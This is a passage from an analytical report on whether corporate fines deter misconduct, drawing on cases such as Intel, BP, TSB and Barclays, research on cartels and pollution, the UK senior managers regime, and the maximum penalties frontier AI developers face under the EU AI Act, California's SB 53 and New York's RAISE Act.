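Many legal systems restrict insurance against penalties because a punishment is supposed to hurt the offender. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority bans insurance against its fines, and California bars insurers from covering wilful wrongdoing. But companies can often insure against having to pay compensation, so whether a payment is labelled a penalty or compensation also affects whether insurance can cover it.

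In 2006 the investment bank Bear Stearns agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a $90 million penalty and $160 million described as disgorgement, for helping clients trade improperly in mutual funds. Its insurers refused to cover the disgorgement because the policy excluded penalties. In 2021 New York's highest court ruled that $140 million of it was not a penalty, because it reflected the clients' gains rather than the bank's. Insurance could therefore cover more than half of the $250 million settlement. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP tried to claim on $750 million of insurance held by Transocean, the rig's owner, but the Supreme Court of Texas ruled against it in 2015.

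Insurance can preserve deterrence, because an insurer can charge a careless company more or require it to take precautions. This works only if the insurer can observe the company's conduct and adjusts the premium before harm occurs.

Credits are common in settlements with banks, which often promise to help customers instead of paying the government. In 2012 the five largest American mortgage servicers, including Bank of America and JPMorgan, agreed to a $25 billion settlement over improper foreclosures. About $20 billion of that was relief for borrowers, which the banks could provide partly by reducing what people owed. They earned up to a dollar of credit for each dollar they wrote off on a first mortgage they owned, and 45 cents if the mortgage belonged to other investors.

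A write-off may cost a bank much less than the credit it earns. Suppose a borrower who owes $300,000 on a house worth $200,000 is about to default, and the bank would recover $150,000 by selling the house. If the bank reduces the debt to $200,000 and the borrower repays in full, it comes out $50,000 ahead and also receives $100,000 of credit. If an investor owns the mortgage, the bank loses none of the principal. The settlement partly allowed for this by giving less credit for investors' loans and for second mortgages that borrowers had long stopped repaying. The relief can still be valuable to borrowers, but its face value is a poor measure of how much the bank is punished. If half of the $7 billion of borrower relief in Bank of America's 2014 settlement consisted of losses the bank would have taken anyway, the settlement's cost falls from $16.65 billion to $13.15 billion before any tax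 relief.

### Intel's appeal

In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for trying to exclude its competitor AMD from the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) summarises the dispute that followed. Intel lost its first appeal in 2014, but the EU's highest court sent the case back in 2017, and in 2022 the General Court annulled much of the decision because the Commission had not sufficiently proved some of the conduct. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for the remaining conduct, paying computer makers to restrict products that used AMD's chips. In December 2025 the General Court cut this to €237 million, 22% of the original fine, partly because the restrictions affected relatively few computers.

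Unlike the companies appealing against Irish GDPR fines, Intel had paid its fine while it appealed, so the Commission had to refund the money with interest. The Commission first paid €38 million in interest, according to Competition Policy International's *Intel wants EU to pay 624m in interest from antitrust fine*. Intel sued for €593 million more. PYMNTS reports that the Commission paid Intel another €515.5 million in November 2024, and Intel dropped its lawsuits, according to *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest* (Crofts, 2025).

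The interest was more than twice the remaining fine, but it was not all profit, because Intel had gone without €1.06 billion for more than twelve years. The interest works out at only about 4% a year. Intel's main saving came from the reduction in the fine. A company that thinks it is equally likely to pay its full fine or win a reduction like Intel's should set s at 0.61.

### Lost reputation

All these corrections reduce the cost of a penalty, but bad publicity can increase it. Customers may leave, lenders may charge more, and business partners may demand stricter terms. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated the losses from such reactions for 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances.

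They measured how far each company's shares fell, relative to the market, as news of the misconduct came out. Part of the fall corrected a price that false accounts had inflated, part reflected expected legal penalties, and they attributed the rest to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth emerged. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and reputation for $2.71, about 7.5 times as much.

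Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied companies sanctioned by the UK's financial regulators and found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine. They calculated these losses by subtracting the penalty from the fall in the company's value around the date of the announcement. They could do this because the British regulators disclosed the full penalty in a single public announcement. American cases often produce several announcements over months or years, which makes it hard to tell which news moved the share price.

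The loss occurred when misconduct harmed customers or investors, but not when it harmed third parties, who had no dealings with the company. In the earlier version of the study, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) found that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on the share price. Investors may have been relieved that the case was over, or may have learned that the company was willing to put profits first.

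American research on environmental violations reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, companies' share prices fell by 0.62% on average, while legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the companies' market value in the cases with penalty data. The part of the fall that could reflect lost reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

The difference makes sense because customers who learn that a company cheats them have a reason to pay less or go elsewhere, while customers of a company that pollutes a distant river still get the same product at the same price. Some may object on principle, but apparently not enough to affect the share price much.

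These multiples should not be applied to every penalty. The average legal penalty in the American fraud study was only $23.5 million, and nine times BP's settlement would be $187 billion, more than the company was worth in 2015. The method also counts losses from other investor worries, such as the prospect of further lawsuits, as lost reputation. BP's shares lost a third of their value after the spill, but Fortune's *BP to pay 18 billion to settle all federal state claims* (2015) linked this to the assets BP sold and the profits it set aside to meet its liabilities. The shares rose nearly 5% when the settlement removed much of the uncertainty.

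For safety harms, a fine can have ten times the deterrent effect when the victims are customers rather than third parties. Suppose that a company can gain $15 million from a violation, with a one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine. If the victims are customers, a reputational loss of nine times the fine raises the total to $100 million, so the company expects to lose $20 million and should comply. If they are third parties and there is no reputational loss, it expects to lose only $2 million, and the fine would have to exceed $75 million to deter it. In their VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

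The people who lost most from the Gulf spill, such as fishermen and hotel owners, were mostly not BP's customers. BP lost tens of billions of dollars because the law made it pay for the damage, not because motorists stopped buying its petrol. If someone used a frontier developer's model to attack a hospital or a power grid, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers either. Its customers might leave if they thought the attack showed that the model was unsafe for them too, but they might stay because it was still the best available. If they stayed, nearly all of the deterrence would have to come from the law.

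## Personal accountability of senior managers in UK banks

Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and by the time the company pays, the manager who made the decision has often left. BP will be paying for the Gulf of Mexico oil spill until 2033, but Tony Hayward, its chief executive at the time, left in October 2010. The corporate lawyer Reuter, in *EU Corporate Fines Hit the Wrong and Fail their Purpose*, points out that most EU countries do not let a company recover a fine from the manager responsible. He concludes that corporate fines cannot deter, because only people can change their behaviour.

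That goes too far, since shareholders can dismiss managers or pay them in shares. But a manager who receives 0.4% of profits loses only $4 million when the company pays a $1 billion fine, and loses nothing if they have already sold their shares and left. One remedy is to penalise the manager directly, as a dissenting FTC commissioner wanted to do with Mark Zuckerberg in 2019. The United Kingdom has tried this across its financial industry.

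### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020). It expanded to insurers in December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms a year later. The FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, enforces the regime alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

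A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a chief executive, a head of risk or another senior manager. It also has to write a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is accountable for. After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to connect failures to individuals because committees had made many of the decisions. The bank itself certifies each year that less senior staff who could still do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

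Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. To punish a manager for a firm's violation, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government dropped this before the regime began.

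A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be prosecuted for a criminal offence and jailed for up to seven years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The offence is of little use against profitable misconduct, which is unlikely to make a bank fail.

### The enforcement record

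In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which broke down at once. Disruption continued until December, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had assured the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence. The fine would have been £116,600, but he received a 30% discount for settling. He was fined five years after the failure and more than three years after he had left TSB. The bank's fine was almost 600 times as large as his.

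The best-known case is that of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, and he kept his job. He later approved a letter to the FCA that played down his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares from him (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*, 2025). Barclays had valued the bonuses and shares he lost at £17.8 million, about 16 times the final fine.

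Neither man's case tests whether the regime deters profitable misconduct. Abarca's mistake earned TSB nothing. According to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), Staley's breaches concerned integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure rather than the duty to take reasonable steps.

Such outcomes are rare. The FCA had opened 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017 and closed 35, but only two people had received final notices, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. The FCA was also starting fewer cases. HSF Kramer (2024) counted 12 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024 up to the time of writing.

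Two penalties from 35 closed cases is a rate of about 6%. If a fine and a ban together cost a manager £10 million, a 6% chance of receiving them is an expected loss of roughly £600,000, less than some bankers' annual bonuses. The chance may be higher for a manager who broke the rules, since some of those investigated were presumably innocent. An investigation can also damage a career even if it ends without a penalty.

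A low number of penalties could also mean that managers are behaving well. A consultancy quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR* rejected this explanation because the FCA had closed so many cases without action. But regulators might close a case because the manager took reasonable steps or because they could not prove that the manager had failed to, and the totals do not separate these cases.

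### Lighter rules from 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026). The regulators made a first set of changes in April 2026, mostly to paperwork and background checks. In October they proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people and to let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. These changes depend partly on a bill that had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The FCA hopes to bring its new rules into effect in the second half of 2027.

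EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the October proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a total cost of roughly £430 million a year. The FCA concedes that less oversight could raise risk, because regulators would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned that notification could let in unsuitable managers.

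The duty to take reasonable steps would remain, so a manager would still face the same penalty for a violation. But in October 2025 the regulators cut the period over which banks must defer senior managers' bonuses from eight years to four. The PRA took five years to penalise Abarca. If other cases take as long, managers will have received their whole bonus before a regulator acts, and the bank would have to recover money it has already paid.

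### Did managers change their behaviour?

Most of the evidence comes from asking people in the industry. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer. But a 2019 FCA review found that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

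The responses to the Treasury's consultation are also opinions, and many came from firms that would save money under lighter rules. Most of the 58 respondents wanted to remove certification from the law, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced accountability among less senior staff.

To measure the regime's effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as whether misconduct fell at banks before it fell at insurers, which came under the regime almost three years later. The PRA's evaluation did not make this comparison. The result would be hard to interpret because insurers already had a similar but lighter regime and the financial crisis had changed banks in many other ways.

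Better evidence that personal liability can affect risk-taking comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied banks there between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws passed. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. But a New England banker lost money automatically when the bank failed, whereas a British regulator must prove that a manager acted unreasonably before imposing a penalty.

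### Ireland, Australia and the United States

Ireland adopted much of the British design in 2023 and has applied it to executives at banks and insurers since July 2024. Its central bank can fine an individual up to €1 million and no longer has to prove a case against the firm first.

Australia relies more on pay. Banks there must defer at least 40% of the most senior executives' bonuses for four years, and reduce the bonus of anyone who fails in their duties. Regulators can disqualify executives, but executives face no fine simply for breaching those duties. This approach avoids long arguments over the size of fines, but it depends on banks to punish their own managers.

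American prosecutors can use a much stricter rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in a few areas, chiefly food and drug safety. It lets them convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and did not, even if the executive did not take part in it or know about it. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the grocery chain Acme Markets, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose contaminated eggs had made many people ill. The doctrine removes most of the difficulty of proving what a manager knew, but it risks punishing someone who was merely careless.

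### How pay and indemnities can cancel a fine

Penalising managers works only if the company does not compensate them for the risk. The model by Admati and colleagues shows how a company might do so. A manager divides the company's resources between a useful activity and a harmful one. Shareholders cannot enforce a contract that rewards breaking the law, so they pay the manager a share of total profit. In the main example, the company earns 4 if it does nothing harmful and 5 if it puts 36% of its resources into misconduct, which does 9 of harm to others. A profit share of 0.4% is enough to make the manager choose misconduct.

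Suppose the authorities now fine the company about 13% of what it earns from misconduct. If the manager's contract stays the same, harm falls to just under 8. But the fine also gives the manager less reason to work hard, so shareholders raise the manager's profit share to 0.42%. The manager then puts more effort into misconduct too, and harm rises to about 8.2. The change in pay cancels roughly a third of the fine's effect, even if shareholders only wanted the manager to work harder.

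A stricter limit on misconduct can also increase harm. If the fine for exceeding the limit is fixed at 0.25, a company will obey a limit slightly above 10% of its resources. If the authorities lower the limit to slightly below 10%, obeying costs more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and returns to 36%, which nearly doubles the harm.

Fining the manager is more effective, unless the company agrees to pay the fine. Suppose the fine for exceeding a limit of 5% is 0.04, twice the manager's original pay. To make the manager break the rule anyway, shareholders would have to raise the manager's share of profit from 0.4% to 9.3%, at a cost of 0.44. Breaking the rule adds only 0.43 to profit, so shareholders do better if the manager complies. But if the company promises to pay the manager's fine, the cost is only 0.04 and the misconduct continues.

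Companies in the United States commonly indemnify their managers, which means promising to cover their legal costs and penalties. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law permits. Delaware does not allow coverage for deliberate crime or fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final court ruling, and few cases get that far. Indemnities also protect managers who could otherwise be ruined by a mistaken accusation. In the UK, the FCA prohibits firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. A bank can still offer higher pay to everyone who takes a risky post, but this costs more than reimbursing only those who are fined.

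### Why discounts for self-reporting can increase harm

In May 2025 the US Justice Department improved its terms for companies that report their own violations, promising not to charge those that do so voluntarily, cooperate fully and put things right.

Discounts on fines for self-reporting are meant to bring more violations to light, but a company will report itself only if it expects to lose less than by staying silent. If it faced a one-in-five chance of a $500 million fine, it would report itself only if the discount brought the fine below $100 million, which would make the violation more profitable than it was without the discount. Admati and colleagues prove that when the opportunity for a violation arises only once, such a discount never reduces harm and may increase it.

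When misconduct continues for years, a discount leads the company to report sooner, which ends the harm earlier, but also to do more harm in the meantime because it expects a smaller fine. The table shows the total harm in their example, where the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting the misconduct in each period.

| Fine as a share of profits from misconduct | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
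|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| One-third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Two-thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

Discounts help slightly when fines are very low but do considerable damage when fines are higher. Raising the fine from one-sixth to two-thirds of profits reduces harm far more than any discount does.

Discounts for compliance programmes have a similar problem. If the fine is two-thirds of profits and a company gets a 40% discount for voluntarily adopting a programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60%, harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law required the same programme without a discount, harm would fall to 5.1.

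These results depend on misconduct remaining profitable after the expected penalty. If a fine took the whole profit, the company in the model would stop the misconduct, and shareholders would have no reason to protect the manager. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The model has a single manager, shareholders who care only about profit, and no loss of reputation. It leaves out the cost of investigations, which self-reporting reduces. A company's report may also give prosecutors the evidence they need to charge individuals.

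Admati and colleagues conclude that criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent, because a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive. But the company can still pay for an expensive defence, and Volkswagen paid to settle criminal charges against two of its executives. Governments have also been reluctant to prosecute executives and have often failed to convict those they charged.

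### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruitment

When something goes wrong, a company may blame an employee who had little power. The only person prosecutors tried over the 737 MAX was a pilot, and Abarca was one of several executives involved in TSB's migration. A statement of responsibilities makes this harder, because the bank has to name a senior person before anything goes wrong. The statement does not help if the chief executive sets an impossible deadline for a project that someone else is responsible for.

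The duty to take reasonable steps also encourages managers to collect proof that they took them. Large firms told the Treasury that yearly certification meant thousands of individual assessments with little benefit, and that they had to update statements of responsibilities even for temporary changes. Some of this paperwork is useful. If Abarca had insisted on written evidence that the supplier was ready, he would have had a better defence and TSB might have had a better launch. It is harder to justify certifying 139,000 people every year on those grounds.

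Several firms also told the Treasury that the prospect of personal liability discourages foreign candidates, especially Americans. The same firms complained about slow approvals and deferred bonuses, so it is unclear how much liability matters by itself. Not every refusal is a loss, since the regime is meant to deter people who do not want to answer for their department's actions. But if careful managers turn down the riskiest posts because a regulator might misjudge them, banks could end up with people who worry less about the rules.

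## Whether larger penalties reduce violations across many firms

Most of the companies in the cases above became famous because something went badly wrong. A company that obeys the law because it fears a fine doesn't make the news, so a collection of scandals can make penalties look less effective than they are. Studies of many firms partly correct for this. The most useful are on price-fixing and pollution, where the authorities have records of hundreds of violations.

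### Cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Its gain comes mainly from the overcharge, the extra amount customers pay. Economists can estimate the overcharge from the difference between prices during the agreement and prices before or after it, so they can compare the fines with the gains.

Fines on cartels rose sharply after 1990. *Antitrust Sanctions* (Ginsburg and Wright, 2012) reports that the average American fine on a company rose from $480,000 in 1990–94 to $44 million in 2005–09. The European Commission's average rose from about €2 million to €46 million. Yet discoveries of international cartels also rose, by the economist John Connor's count, from between four and six a year in the early 1990s to about 35 a year in 2003–05. The fines may have failed to deter, the authorities may have got better at detection, or both. Detection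 may have improved because governments had begun to offer leniency to cartel members that confessed, which gives each member a reason to betray the others.

Connor calculated that sanctions would have to be four times a global cartel's expected profits to deter it. With the law professor Robert Lande, he later estimated in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012) that American sanctions were only 9% to 21% of the level needed. Combe and Monnier reached a similar conclusion about Europe in *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), which compares the fines on 64 cartels with estimates of their gains. But Allain, Boyer and colleagues argued in *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* (2011) that this result depends on fragile assumptions and that many recent European fines were already high enough.

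Much depends on whether one reads the estimates of cartel detection as annual or lifetime rates. The underlying studies estimated the chance of detection in any one year, at 13% to 17% for American cartels and about 13% for European ones. Ginsburg and Wright treat these figures as the share of cartels that the authorities ever catch, and think that leniency has since raised that share to about 25%.

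Suppose a cartel earns its members an extra €20 million a year for six years, about the average cartel length in one study that Ginsburg and Wright cite. The total gain is €120 million. If the authorities eventually catch only 15% of cartels, sanctions must exceed €800 million to deter this one. If they catch 15% each year, the chance of catching it within six years is about 62%, and sanctions of roughly €190 million would be enough. The right figure probably lies between the two, because the estimates come from cartels that the authorities eventually caught, and nobody knows how many they never found.

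Ginsburg and Wright also point to repeat offenders such as the chemical company BASF, which had 26 judgments against it worldwide between 1990 and 2009. That count doesn't measure how often BASF offended again after paying a fine. One global cartel can lead to judgments in several countries, and a company with many products has many chances to join a cartel.

### Punishing the people who fix prices

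Ginsburg and Wright think current sanctions are too weak, but they would punish individuals rather than raise corporate fines further. An employee who fixes prices bears almost none of the company's fine, and shareholders cannot monitor what sales managers say to competitors. Even a company's own lawyers may fail to notice. In one American case, two executives who had been fixing prices for years pretended in front of one company's general counsel that they were meeting for the first time.

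Their proposal adds disqualification from management jobs to fines and prison. Disqualification would also apply to directors and officers who negligently failed to prevent the cartel. It costs the public far less than prison and keeps offenders out of the kind of job that made the offence possible.

Their own evidence is a problem for this argument. Between 1990–94 and 2005–09, the average American prison sentence for these offences rose from 247 days to 717, and they find no sign that cartels declined as a result. They reply that the sentences are probably still too light, but a supporter of higher corporate fines could say the same about fines. When they wrote, only the United Kingdom had disqualified anyone over a cartel, and only in one case, so nobody could measure the effect of disqualification.

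### Fines on paper mills

Pollution records allow a more direct test because some American plants must report their own discharges every month. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used these reports to follow 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported 423 violations of their limits for two common water pollutants. Regulators imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

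After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the next year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward argue that the fine gave the regulator a reputation for enforcing the rules, so managers at other mills raised their estimates of p. The effect on other mills fell by more than half in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no measurable effect.

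Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%.

The main weakness is the small number of fines, which came from just eight regulators. A regulator may also fine a mill as part of a wider crackdown, or after a run of violations that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward allowed for lasting differences between states and between mills, but this does not rule out a temporary crackdown. Mills could have lied in their reports, though they reported violations about as often when an inspector was present as when none was.

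### Clean Air Act violations that paid

Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* (2023) reports much bleaker results from 845 civil cases under the Clean Air Act against power stations, refineries and other large industrial sites. A company that breaks this law typically delays buying equipment such as a chimney filter. It has to buy the equipment eventually, so its gain is what it earns on the money in the meantime.

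Atkinson estimated these gains using the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) method and subtracted the penalties. The company profited in 36% of cases, including nearly all of the largest violations. Penalties totalled $961 million, and gains totalled $4.15 billion. The companies that profited did so even though the EPA had caught them, so a higher chance of detection would not have been enough to deter them.

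In 2015, for example, the mining company ASARCO settled a case over an Arizona copper smelter that had broken emission rules since 2005. It agreed to install pollution controls at an estimated cost of $150 million, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on other projects, such as paving a local road. Atkinson estimates that ASARCO gained $32.6 million by delaying compliance, more than twice the $13.5 million it paid for the penalty and projects. The law would have allowed a penalty of about $139 million.

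The EPA's data do not give the start and end of each violation, so Atkinson measured each delay from the day the agency referred the case to the Justice Department to the day the government filed its complaint in court. This almost certainly understates the delays. With the actual dates and costs, ASARCO's gain may have been as high as $185 million.

The cost of compliance is also an estimate, but the EPA would have had to overstate it about fivefold for the total gain to disappear. The companies' total gains would have exceeded their penalties even if they had earned only 2% more than the rise in construction costs on the money they saved. The EPA's method assumes a return of between about 7% and 11% a year, which could be considered generous.

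In every case where the violation was profitable, the EPA had the authority to impose a larger penalty, and its own policy called for one. Atkinson suspects that officials settle for less because they want the pollution to stop soon, and a company facing a large penalty is more likely to fight it in court. The average settlement of a profitable violation cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 15,000 tons a year, so the benefits of settling quickly can be large.

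### How both findings can be true

Small fines can deter paper mills while larger ones fail to deter power companies, because power companies gain much more from violations. Suppose a mill can save $10,000 by neglecting its water treatment for a month, and the likely fine is $48,000. If its managers put the chance of a fine at 5%, the expected fine is $2,400, so they neglect the treatment. After the regulator fines a neighbouring mill, they raise their estimate to 30%. The expected fine is now $14,400, which is more than the mill would save, so they keep the treatment running.

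Suppose a power company can save $30 million by delaying new equipment, and the largest penalty it expects is $5 million. It will delay even if it is certain to pay. Fining another power company won't change that decision unless the fine is large enough to raise the penalty the first company expects.

Atkinson's results fit this explanation. When the gain was below about $700,000, the typical EPA penalty exceeded it. But among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top 5% it was 16.7 times.

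The samples also differ. Shimshack and Ward observed mills that complied as well as mills that did not, while Atkinson had only violators that the government took to court. His data therefore exclude companies that obeyed the law for fear of a fine. His 36% is the share of sanctioned violators that profited, and the share of all companies that could profit from breaking the law may be higher or lower.

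### Reviews of corporate deterrence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis, which means it averages the effects found in many such studies. It covers new laws, penalties, inspections and other official measures. The table shows some of its averages for penalties alone and for combinations of measures. A positive correlation means that stronger measures went with fewer violations.

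| | Number of results | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone, companies | 10 | 0.083 | –0.02 to 0.18 |
| Combined measures, companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| Penalties alone, individuals | 11 | 0.029 | –0.08 to 0.14 |
| Combined measures, individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

Two years later, the same team published a revised analysis of 80 results from 58 studies, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They found a consistent deterrent effect only for combined measures, and no significant effect for penalties alone. They recommend a mixture of measures, and think regular inspections combined with education or cooperation may also work well.

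The 2014 figures for companies don't show that penalties are ineffective. The average effect for penalties alone is only slightly lower than for combined measures, and the two intervals mostly overlap. One result is statistically significant and the other narrowly misses, which is poor evidence that they differ. Both effects are small, since a correlation of 0.1 means that the measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

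The studies behind these averages are often weak. Most compare firms at a single point in time, and firms that break more rules also attract more penalties, which can hide a deterrent effect. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, so better research might lower the averages. The term "corporate crime" also covers everything from a late report to a global cartel. In a later article, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to show that averaging results is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely.

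Newer work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that follow corporate offending over time, which makes it easier to tell whether a penalty came before a change in behaviour. The narrative review describes these studies without averaging their results, so it does not replace the earlier estimates. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) published a plan for a new meta-analysis, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, but the results do not seem to have appeared yet.

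### What managers say

A penalty can deter only through what managers believe about it, so some researchers ask them. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law for *How Much Does It Hurt?* (2008). Managers reported concern about a range of consequences besides the fine, including damage to the company's reputation. But managers may give answers that sound responsible, and a survey cannot show what they would do if a violation were very profitable.

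Ginsburg and Wright cite a 2007 survey for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, then the country's competition authority. Executives and their lawyers ranked criminal penalties as the strongest reason to obey competition law, followed by disqualification of directors. This supports the case for punishing individuals, though people may rank penalties that would hurt them personally above those that would hurt their employer.

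### Size against certainty

In the deterrence condition, the size and the probability of a fine matter equally, but real managers may respond more to one than to the other. Earnhart and Friesen (2023) tested this in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, using data on wastewater from American chemical plants. Where sanctions were already likely and large, increasing either their probability or their size reduced pollution, and probability had the bigger effect. Where both were low, increasing either was followed by more pollution.

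In an earlier version, which covers 508 large plants from 1995 to 2001, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) offer an explanation. Some managers comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators, and a weak threat may reduce that willingness without giving them a strong financial reason to comply. The small fine at the Haifa day-care centres may have had the same effect. But the average chemical plant discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, so the results mostly concern how far plants stayed below their limits. A company choosing whether to break the law may respond differently.

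The same two economists got different answers with other methods. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2012), also the title of an earlier-cited paper, found in laboratory experiments that a more severe punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart 2012) gave environmental managers hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to severity and probability. One possible reason for the difference is that experimenters can tell participants the odds of punishment, while plant managers have to guess them from what happens to other plants.

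The evidence from real plants therefore suggests that making fines more certain deters violations more than making them larger. A regulator that rarely acts can achieve a lot by fining more violators, as the paper mills show. But once a company is sure to pay, p is 1 and cannot rise further. If the fine is still smaller than the gain, as it was for ASARCO, only a larger penalty or some other sanction can deter the company.

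Most of the sanctions in these studies are far smaller than those in the famous cases. The largest penalty Atkinson found for a violation of this kind, including environmental projects, was $24 million, about 0.5% of the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019. The pollution studies also mostly compare individual plants. Even when a plant belongs to a very large company, a local manager's decision about water treatment is a poor guide to how a board treats a product that brings in billions.

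Cartel research comes closer to covering very large companies and fines. Its repeat offenders include Shell and Mitsubishi, and 18 American cartel fines between 1996 and 2009 exceeded $100 million. The repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's data were also very large, though the data count prosecutions rather than violations. Researchers lack a comparison group for companies of Meta's size, as they do for the largest GDPR fines, because there are so few such companies and regulators have already penalised most of them.

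## Penalties that frontier AI developers face now

Governments have only recently passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and no fines under them had been reported by early December 2026. The expected penalty therefore depends on the legal maximums and on how likely it seems that authorities will use them.

### The maximum penalties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a model developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

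The same maximum applies if a developer withholds information, refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. Article 101 has no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives one of 1%. That figure seems to come from a different part of the act. The 3% cap is below the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Lawfare points out. It is also below the GDPR's 4% and the Digital Markets Act's 10%.

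California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. A developer can also be liable for failing to follow its own framework, as Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law* explains.

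New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these limits down to $1 million and $3 million.

There is no equivalent federal law. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

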